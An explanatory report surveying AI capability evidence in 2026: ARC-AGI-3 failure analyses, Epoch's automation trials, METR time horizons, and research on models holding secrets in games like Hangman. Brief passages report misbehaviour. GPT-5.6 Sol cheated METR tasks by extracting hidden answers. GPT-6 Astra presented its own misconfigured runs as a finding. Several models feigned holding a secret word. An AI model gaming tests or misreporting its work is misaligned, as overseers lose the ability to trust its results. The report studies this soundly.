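ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs on the public games to find the reasons for the early failures. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the private games, and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. For each public game, ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

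Most often, the models noticed what an action did but failed to work out how to use it. In the painting game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour the paint. It never combined these into a plan to turn the container the right way and then pour, and it scored 0%.

Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball to break bricks, when the task was to find the right combination of keys. Knowledge from training hurt the models here because a slight visual resemblance led them to adopt a whole set of wrong rules.

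A model could win a level without understanding the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions even though it misinterpreted clicking as teleporting its character. The level was simple enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 produced more theories, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, then went back to suggesting the game might be Tetris or the Tower of Hanoi. Its explanations came from a separate run in which the foundation asked for more detail about its reasoning, so they may not match its scored runs.

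GPT-6 Astra was much better at turning its observations into rules and plans. It kept notes in a compact code it invented as it played. One note in a game with adjustable mechanisms read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for the parts with colours 8 and 10. Another recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and facing direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Precise notes are valuable under the Standard harness because a model loses whatever it leaves out of them. Other models wrote similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more exact and denser. ARC Prize did not test Astra when it had to write its notes in ordinary sentences, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the notation.

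When another harness let Astra run code, Astra wrote software for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against the screen.

Under the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to keep needing much more exploration than people, even after they learned to finish the games. The comparison favours the model in one respect, because the human players had no scratch pad and had to remember everything they discovered.

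### Were the games really new to the models?

In April 2026 the foundation itself cautioned against reading too much into high scores. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models work well only where the underlying model already knows a lot about the subject and answers can be checked exactly. It says human reasoning does not depend on subject knowledge in this way. On this view, a model gets better at a new kind of problem when a company pays for training in it, and remains weak elsewhere.

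The failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fit that account well, since both models fell back on familiar games when faced with an unfamiliar one. The later results count against the claim about knowledge. The foundation had decided in advance what would count as new, removed cultural clues that a model might recognise, and hidden the games it used for scoring. Astra still worked out the rules, usually in fewer moves than a person. One could reply that Astra already knew the subject from reading a great deal about video games and computer code, but that makes the claim very hard to test, since almost any success could then count as proof that the model knew enough beforehand.

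The condition about checking answers fits the evidence better. In every ARC-AGI-3 game, the same action has the same effect in the same situation, and the player can tell when a level is complete. A model can therefore test each idea and get a clear result. Success in these games is not evidence that a model would do as well where feedback is late, ambiguous or missing.

A more practical worry is that companies trained their models on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how this can invalidate a test even when its questions stay secret. A company can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, use a program to check the solutions, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that every secret puzzle resembles one in the training data, leaving the model little to work out during the test.

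The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the companies intended it. Its published evidence is that Gemini 3 used the right colour names for the numbers in the puzzles. That shows familiarity with the format. It doesn't show how many such puzzles were in the training data, whether a company had generated more of them, or how much they raised the score. Cognizant's small network is better evidence that such training can be effective, since it reached 76% on ARC-AGI-1 after training only on such puzzles. Scores on the two older tests are therefore weak evidence that a model can handle something new.

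The evidence that models were specially trained for ARC-AGI-3 is circumstantial. The foundation had shown an early version in the summer of 2025, so companies had time to prepare for the format. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's sudden improvement, that independent tests suggested narrower gains, and that reinforcement learning and specially labelled data were plausible causes. The competition also shows that preparing for this type of game raises scores, since systems built for it scored above 70% while most small general-purpose models scored below 6%.

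Anthropic's own models, though, offer a little evidence that practice on similar games isn't enough. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%, while the smaller Haiku 5.5, released nine days later, scored only 2.82%. If practice were enough, one might expect Haiku to have gained more from it. But Anthropic may have trained the two models differently, and the foundation doesn't state in its list whether it tested them with the same harness.

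Training on similar games could teach a model useful habits, such as trying each key once and writing down the result, but not the rules of a game that its developers had never seen. People who grew up with video games bring the same kind of experience to the test, though far less of it. The 2026 scores are best read as evidence that leading models can quickly learn the rules of a new game within a type of game that their developers knew about. It is less certain how they would do on a type of puzzle that was also new to the developers. The closest to such a test was the launch in March, when every model scored below 1%, but the models that scored well later in the year did not exist then.

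### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but did not claim that Astra was AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, mainly because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. A player may have to discover a game's goal, but someone has already chosen that goal and made sure it can be reached.

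ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027, is meant to test what the organisers call the "invention gap". Faisal says its tasks will require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. The organisers think leading models can now work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. They give as examples OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. People had posed both problems long before any model worked on them.

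## Does the ability extend to open-ended work?

Most paid work, unlike a level of ARC-AGI-3, does not end in a clear win. A market report or a plan for an experiment can fail in many ways, and often only another person can judge whether it did. By late 2026 a model and a mathematician had together proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, yet no model met the standard that one research organisation sets for its own staff.

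### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. His hypothesis matters because these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard formula for estimating that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

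Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, writing the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps small enough for a program to check against fixed rules of logic, and the program rejects the proof if any step is invalid. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People don't have to read all those lines to trust the result, but they do have to confirm that the theorem's statement in Lean, which is tiny compared with the proof, matches what Riemann meant.

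This is better evidence of originality than any puzzle score, because no proof existed for Claude to recall. Alpöge's involvement makes it hard to say how far Claude would have got alone. Mathematics also has an advantage over most other work, because Lean can check each step a model writes. If a step fails, the model can try another, as many times as its owners' budget allows.

### Work at Epoch AI

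Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried three times in 2026 to hand its own work to models. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by Anson Ho, describes the first attempt, in February. Ho argues that benchmarks mostly contain tidy tasks with definite answers because they have to run quickly and automatically. He gave models three messier tasks, and they failed all of them. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the predictions differed from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small errors after about forty comments that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article to the publishing site Substack but made up the footnotes.

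In a larger study that Epoch ran in October, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the background information a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

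In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models by the share of requirements they met from the list Epoch would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% meant Epoch would be happy to automate the task. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put models 65% of the way to automation, since the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. Someone also has to find and fix what the models got wrong.

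In November, Epoch tested six newer models and graded their work by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

Most of the faults were errors of judgment. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failed runs as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still made an overcrowded chart, while Epoch's designer had made a clean, simple one.

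In the November study's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference makes the other faults harder to fix, because a model gains little from writing a second draft if it can't tell which draft is better. When the task is a proof, the model can rely on Lean to check its work.

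Eleven tasks from one organisation make a small sample, and Epoch's standards include a house style that a new employee would also need time to learn. The Remote Labor Index is broader, with 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and count the projects on which the AI's version is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the best result in mid-2026 as 16.1%, for Claude Fable 5. The best result eight months earlier was 2.5%. Models still failed most projects, but they were improving quickly at work that had to be graded by people.

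Epoch has also seen some progress of this kind. It dropped a basic chart-making task from its study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. It has models attempt tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

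p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b controls how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model completes 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The eight hours are the time a person would need, not the time the model spends working, and the model still fails some shorter tasks.

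METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's mid-2026 model, was very uncertain because it depends heavily on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

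| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which most affect the upper end of the curve. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The cheating also shows that a model can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the work.

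METR's latest estimates date from 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

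Inside AI companies, the figures are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents therefore succeeded half the time on tasks of around two hours, about a twentieth of a work week.

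Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. He estimates that models can handle tasks of 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's, while estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times reflect a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap, which fits Naam's view that real work is messier than benchmark tasks.

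Naam also concludes that models are improving much more slowly at real work than forecasts based on benchmarks predict. This conclusion is less certain because researchers may give models harder tasks as the models get better, which would hide some of the improvement.

OpenAI's results also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Such code is fairly easy to test, so the lack of a clear way to check the work can't be the only reason agents fail.

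### New ideas in research

Some of METR's new tasks require judgment about research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Models also struggled to find a new idea when its value was easy to measure. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a better way of training AI. They compared the results with a method recently published by people, which the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. The best attempt achieved only 15% of that method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Testing each idea required a costly experiment,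 whereas a step in a Lean proof can be checked quickly.

A study of 936 AI agents found a similar lack of new ideas. People chose broad themes, and each agent typically took one study from literature review to publication. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. The agents' papers scored higher for rigour, but those scores may be too high, because reviews based on the text alone missed flaws that were found when someone ran the code.

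OpenAI's researchers have seen the same weakness in their daily work. They said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They also thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions. But one pre-training researcher credited an agent with important ideas, and another doubted that the human advantage would last.

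### Do models that do well on one test do well on others?

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They often explain this with a common factor, a single quantity that contributes to every score. In the simplest version, a person's standardised score on test j is

z = λ × g + s

where g is the common factor, λ is how strongly test j depends on it, and s is whatever is specific to that test. If two tests have λ values of 0.9 and 0.8, and nothing else links them, their scores have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

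The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to AI by giving each model one overall score based on many benchmarks. The index can predict other results. Naam notes that, among the models METR had tested, a score five points higher was associated with about twice the time horizon at 80% success.

A strong common factor would show that models' abilities rise together, so that results on some tests predict results on others, but not that a single mechanism produces them all. Newer models usually have more training of every kind, so they would beat older ones at both chemistry and coding even if the two skills had nothing in common. A common factor also provides little evidence about abilities that the tests don't measure, and most benchmarks leave out work that a program can't grade.

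Comparing models released at about the same time reduces the first problem and shows clear differences. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks these results down by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra differ by 17 points on Epoch's own work, even though they roughly tie on the index. The index is a good guide to broad progress over time, but it poorly predicts which of two leading models will be better at a particular job.

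### A general ability, or training on what can be checked?

One explanation of these results is that models have a general ability that is better developed in some areas than in others. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, takes roughly this view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing. He defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, and considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there.

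Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. The model read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games. He also told it to start a business. It screened 22 ideas, chose a news service for equipment sales staff, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. These examples show an impressive range, but one user selected them, and a business plan is unproven until customers pay.

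The other explanation is that models become good at whatever developers can train them on, mostly tasks with answers that a program can check. The ARC Prize Foundation made a similar argument in April. Correct answers are easy to reward in mathematics and coding, but success is much harder to reward when it is vague or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports.

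This second explanation accounts better for where the gaps are, provided that a useful check has to be quick and inexpensive as well as clear. It explains results in the strategy game Slay the Spire less well, since any program can score the game. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Developers may simply not have trained models on this game, but the explanation is then hard to test unless they disclose what they trained on.

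The two explanations predict different things about open-ended work that developers have not trained models to do. If models have a general ability, they should get better at such work as they improve at mathematics and coding. If progress depends on the supply of checkable tasks, they should improve little until developers find a way to grade the work and train models on it. The rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 16.1% is consistent with general ability, but it could also come from training on office work, which companies can grade by paying experts to write detailed marking schemes. Outsiders don't know how much of this training the models had.

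A developer could learn more by giving one of two copies of a model extra training on checkable problems, then having people grade both copies' open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is close to such a trained copy, and it remained limited at writing despite its gains in mathematics. That favours the second explanation, though a much stronger model might carry more of its gains over to open-ended work.

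## Can a model keep something in mind without writing it down?

Much of the success of reasoning models comes from the intermediate steps they write. People can do some of this work in their heads. They can think of a word and stick to it while someone else guesses the letters, or keep a running total while unpacking the shopping. Working memory is psychologists' term for this ability to hold information for a short time and manipulate it.

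A language model can in principle recompute a running total whenever it needs it, because the total follows from what is already in the context. But if the model picks a secret word out of thousands and nothing records the choice, it can't work out from the conversation which word it picked.

### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested models released up to April 2025 with three games. In the first, the user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. A standard reply confirms that the model has chosen one, and the user then asks whether the number is, say, 4. They ran this test on 17 models, with 200 separate conversations for each of the ten possible questions.

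Suppose a model really has chosen a number and answers honestly. It will say yes to a question about 4 only when it has chosen 4, so its chance of saying yes to 4 equals its chance of having chosen 4. Since it must have chosen exactly one of the ten numbers,

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

The model can pick some numbers more often than others and the total will still be 1. If it picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the other 40%, it will say yes 60% of the time when asked about 7 and 40% of the time when asked about 3. With 200 conversations per question, chance would typically shift the measured total by no more than 0.07.

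Eleven of the 17 models had totals of 0.05 or less, meaning they answered "no" to almost every number. GPT-4.1 never answered "yes", while DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64. Huang and colleagues think the models' answers reflected how likely a guess was to be right. Any single guess is probably wrong, so "no" is the most likely answer to each question, even though "no" cannot be correct for all ten numbers.

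A few totals were close to 1, including 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This doesn't show that these models had chosen a number, because a model with no number in mind that said yes at random to one question in ten would also have a total of 1. The check can therefore rule out a choice but not confirm one. GPT-4o's total also depended on the range. It was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20. When the only options were 1 and 2, GPT-4o said no to both.

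### The yes-no game and the number trick

In the second game, the model is asked to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. Someone with an object in mind needs only one comparison per question, but a model without one has to find an answer that fits all its earlier ones, which gets harder as they accumulate. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of 200 games, with an average of about 75 questions before the first contradiction. The smaller GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in every game, after about 41 questions on average.

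Huang and colleagues blame these contradictions mainly on the lack of a stored object. But in their own control experiment, they told GPT-4o at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, and it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the contradictions must therefore have another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects, so the yes-no game is weak evidence about memory.

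The third game is a mind-reading trick. The model thinks of four numbers, say 3, 8, 5 and 1, and repeats them to get 3 8 5 1 3 8 5 1. It moves the first number to the end, which gives 8 5 1 3 8 5 1 3. It then moves the first three numbers to somewhere in the middle of the others, which could give 3 8 5 1 8 5 1 3. The first and last numbers are now the same, whichever four it started with. The model sets the first one aside, then discards the rest in a series of further moves until only its duplicate remains. Finally, the user asks for both numbers, which should match.

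When models answered without written steps, nine of the 11 models with a score matched the two numbers in fewer than 6% of 150 attempts. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, matched them in 26%. Reasoning models generally did much better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and OpenAI's o3-mini 96.7% of the time, although the newer o4-mini succeeded only 36% of the time.

R1's perfect score doesn't show that it had four numbers in mind from the start. It could have made them up when it reached the final question and then worked through all the moves in its reasoning. A model that recognised the trick could also pass by naming any number twice.

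### Why there was no choice to remember

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) explains why a model can't silently make a random choice. When the weights are fixed, the model's internal state depends only on the tokens it has processed. Randomness enters only when software selects the next token. Two conversations with exactly the same text therefore leave the model in the same state.

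Shkolnikov asked two open-weight models from 2026, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every conversation was identical up to that point, so a model can't have chosen different options in different conversations. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers ranged across all ten.

In another version, Shkolnikov added a line to the context giving the model's secret choice as number 8. The models then assigned about 99.9% probability to that option. Shkolnikov also let a model pick an option at random in the normal way and added the result to its context. Its later answers favoured that option in about 99% of cases. These models could keep to a secret choice very reliably, as long as it was in the text they received.

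This test closely repeats the number-guessing game on two newer models, and the basic result held. Both are medium-sized open-weight models, though, and the test didn't include the leading commercial models of late 2026. The argument about identical text applies to models of any size that work this way.

### The Hangman proof

Hangman turns the same problem into a longer task. One player, the host, thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter. The other guesses letters, and the host fills in the correct ones. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to define a broader class of "private state interactive tasks". In these tasks, an agent first chooses a secret s from a set of possibilities, then must answer each message x according to a fixed rule R(s, H, x), where H is the public transcript so far. In Hangman, the set is a dictionary, and the rule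 gives the positions of a guessed letter in the word.

The paper uses two further definitions:

- An agent is consistent if all its replies follow the rule for one fixed secret.
- It preserves secrecy if, until the rules of the game give the answer away, at least one other secret still fits the transcript.

An ordinary chatbot, in this analysis, sees only the public transcript. Its reply y is a random draw from probabilities that depend on nothing else:

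y ~ π(· | H, x)

Baldelli and colleagues prove that an agent whose only memory is the public transcript can't guarantee both consistency and secrecy. Suppose the board in a game of Hangman shows C _ T and the player guesses A. The agent should say yes if the secret word is CAT and no if it is COT. The transcript is the same in both cases, so the agent has the same chance of saying yes each time, and it can't be certain to be right both times. A random reply would sometimes be wrong in either case. The agent could write the word in the transcript, but then the word would no longer be secret.

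The researchers tested this with Hangman and a medical game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns they split the conversation into six copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the other five they asked it to confirm or deny a different candidate, one of which was the secret it had revealed. A model passed if it confirmed that secret and denied the other four candidates. The table gives the range of pass rates for four open-weight reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 50 games per model and set-up.

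| What the model could see | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Public transcript only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Public transcript plus one of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A private note that it rewrote when it chose to | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| A private note that the software updated every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems are meant to recall facts from past conversations. They stored what the player had said, such as the letters guessed, but not the secret word, because it had never appeared in the conversation. The private note did contain the word, and one such note listed "planet" along with the remaining lives, the letters guessed so far and the current pattern.

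Even with a private memory, Qwen3 32B did badly at the illness game, largely because it often revealed the illness to the player. Models also did worse when they had to decide when to update the note, so the software's fixed routine accounts for part of the success.

### Could a fixed rule replace the memory?

The proof has a gap because it assumes that the same transcript could go with two different secrets. That isn't true of an agent whose word depends only on the transcript, such as one that plays "planet" in every game. This agent sees only the transcript, but it meets the paper's definitions of consistency and secrecy, because all its replies follow the rules for one fixed word and other words still fit the board for most of the game. So the theorem applies to agents that must be free to choose between several words in the same situation, not to every agent that can host a game of Hangman.

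An agent could follow a less obvious rule than always using the same word, such as counting the letters in the player's opening message and using the total to pick a word from a long list. It would forget the word after every turn and work it out again on the next one. Players who started the game differently would usually get different words. *LatLM* (2026), which concerns models that write several lines of text in parallel, describes the same effect. If the software always selects the most likely token, the model can predict a choice in another line without seeing it, because both lines start from the same prompt and weights. If the software selects tokens at random, the model cannot predict the choice from any other part of the text.

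Some models come close to a fixed choice by accident. With its randomness turned almost off in the number-guessing game, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5% of conversations and its total was 0.985, almost like a player who always picks 7. GPT-OSS 120B strongly preferred "planet" in Hangman and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in the illness game. This may be why it scored up to 50% in the illness game with memory systems that hadn't stored its secret, a result that the proof alone doesn't explain.

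Even with randomness turned off, a model's answers can be inconsistent, because each new question changes the context. In an informal experiment with randomness off, a model from the French company Mistral responded that it had chosen a number between 1 and 100. Its answer to one question put the number above fifty, but its answer to a different question, asked from the same starting point, put it at fifty or below. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, gave similar results. To stay consistent, a model has to apply the same rule on every turn, and these models evidently did not.

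A fixed rule keeps the word secret from a player who sees only the conversation, but not from one who can start a second copy of the same conversation and ask for the answer, as the researchers did in their tests. Writing the word in a simple code such as Base64 hides it from a casual reader, but anyone can decode it. A private note avoids both problems, but the company that runs the software can still read it. Baldelli and colleagues add that a place where a model can hide things from the user also needs monitoring.

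### Discarded notes or a missing ability?

When a model fails at Hangman, the cause may lie more in the chat software than in the model. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played the game with Google's Gemini 3, whose interface showed a summary of its reasoning. The model chose "GALAXY" and displayed six blanks. When the researchers asked whether the word contained an A, its reasoning gave the word as "JUNGLE", and it answered no. The model had written its original word in its reasoning, but the software discarded that reasoning between turns.

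The pass rates in the table support this explanation. The same models went from 12% or less at Hangman to at least 82% when the software kept their reasoning. A person who completely forgot choosing a word after each guess would have the same trouble.

The saved reasoning took up about ten times as much context as the other methods, while the private notes typically needed fewer than 100 tokens. Discarding old reasoning is therefore a reasonable design for most conversations, but it works badly for games with a secret.

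Huang and colleagues regard written notes as a workaround rather than a solution. They point out that schools still teach arithmetic although calculators exist, and argue that people rely on silent memory as well as on thinking aloud. They are right that a model has nowhere to keep a random choice except in text. But they also treat the failure of larger models to improve as evidence of a deeper lack of ability, which doesn't follow, because adding weights can't recover information that was never stored. A private note is enough for a system that needs to host a game, run a negotiation or play a patient for medical students.

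The games did reveal a failure that better software wouldn't necessarily fix. Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all answered the question about the letter A as if they had a word to check, though they had none. They admitted this only when the researchers asked them directly.

### Keeping track of something that changes

When a model has to keep a running total or follow a moving object, everything it needs is in the context, so it doesn't need a record of a secret choice. It is limited by how much it can work out before producing the next token.

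Suppose a coin is under one of several cups, and a text lists eight swaps of two cups each. If a model followed the coin through one swap per layer, it would need eight layers to work out where the coin ended up.

A quicker method is for the model to combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, which turns eight swaps into four combined moves. It can then combine these into two moves, and those two into one. This takes three rounds instead of eight because the model can combine all the pairs in a round at the same time. This method may help explain why, in He and colleagues' experiments, networks with twice as many layers could follow almost four times as many items. But the number of layers is fixed, so any method that needs more rounds for longer lists eventually runs out of layers.

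Writing out the reasoning avoids this limit, as it did with GPT-4's short sums, because the model then has to handle only one more swap in each pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes this as moving the intermediate state into the output.

Questions that need few dependent steps don't benefit as much. In the same paper, three models without a hidden reasoning phase scored 68% to 95% on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC, although their replies could be only 32 tokens long. (This ARC is a set of school science questions and has nothing to do with ARC-AGI.)

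Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models on 43 benchmarks from different fields without letting them write out any reasoning. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. METR's estimates for models that can write and use tools are many hours, although for different kinds of task. So unwritten reasoning was useful by then, but it could replace only a small part of what models do in writing.

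How much a model can reason without writing also matters for safety, because people can check its written reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful but can't read the steps it doesn't write. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) calls measuring unwritten reasoning an important step towards judging whether such checks will work, and notes that researchers know much less about it than about written reasoning.

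### Counting identical letters

Counting is perhaps the simplest test of keeping track. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked 126 language model versions how many letters there were in lists such as "a, a, a, a, a". The models couldn't use tools and had to reply with a single number.

The test starts with 16 lists of around 32 letters, whose exact lengths vary by up to 20% either way. For lists with a central length of L, the researchers calculate

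error = average of |answer − true count| / L

If the error is below 5%, the test moves on to longer lists. Otherwise, it searches for the longest lists the model can still count. A model that only estimates the length usually can't pass, because each list has a different number of letters.

Every model had a limit on how high it could count, generally far below the number of tokens it could accept. Models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, counted almost perfectly up to that limit and then abruptly began to guess, often giving round numbers such as 500 or 1,000. For several models, changing the letter or separator in the list changed the limit, which suggests that they hadn't learned one general method of counting.

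Reasoning versions of models often used several times as many tokens as ordinary versions, but their limits rose only slightly or even fell. This is surprising, since written steps help so much with other tasks. Dai and Fan conclude that extra reasoning can't restore a count that the model lost while reading the list. Identical letters may also make written counting unusually hard. A model has to track which letter it has reached to number them one by one, and the fortieth "a" looks the same as the forty-first. The result is therefore a poor guide to tasks whose steps all look different.

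The number of layers can't be the whole explanation either. A network could count different parts of the list at the same time and add the results, so counting doesn't have to happen in order, as a series of swaps does. Dai and Fan say that no single mechanism yet explains the failure. They list limited numerical precision and the way models represent position among the possible causes.

Dai and Fan also examined the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google that made its first mistake at 27 letters. Up to that point, a pattern in the activations rose steadily with the count. The pattern broke down where the answers went wrong, after which the model gave 60 and later 100 for lists of different lengths. They could change the model's answer by replacing the activations for a list of ten letters with those from a list of another length, so the internal count affected the output.

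GPT-5.4 mini made more counting errors when it also had to answer a reasoning or coding question than when the prompt contained irrelevant code of the same length. Keeping a second count interfered less than those questions did. People can similarly lose count during a difficult conversation, though the causes may differ.

The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The newer models it tested often had higher limits than the older ones, so the limits may have risen again since.

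### Reading an unwritten state

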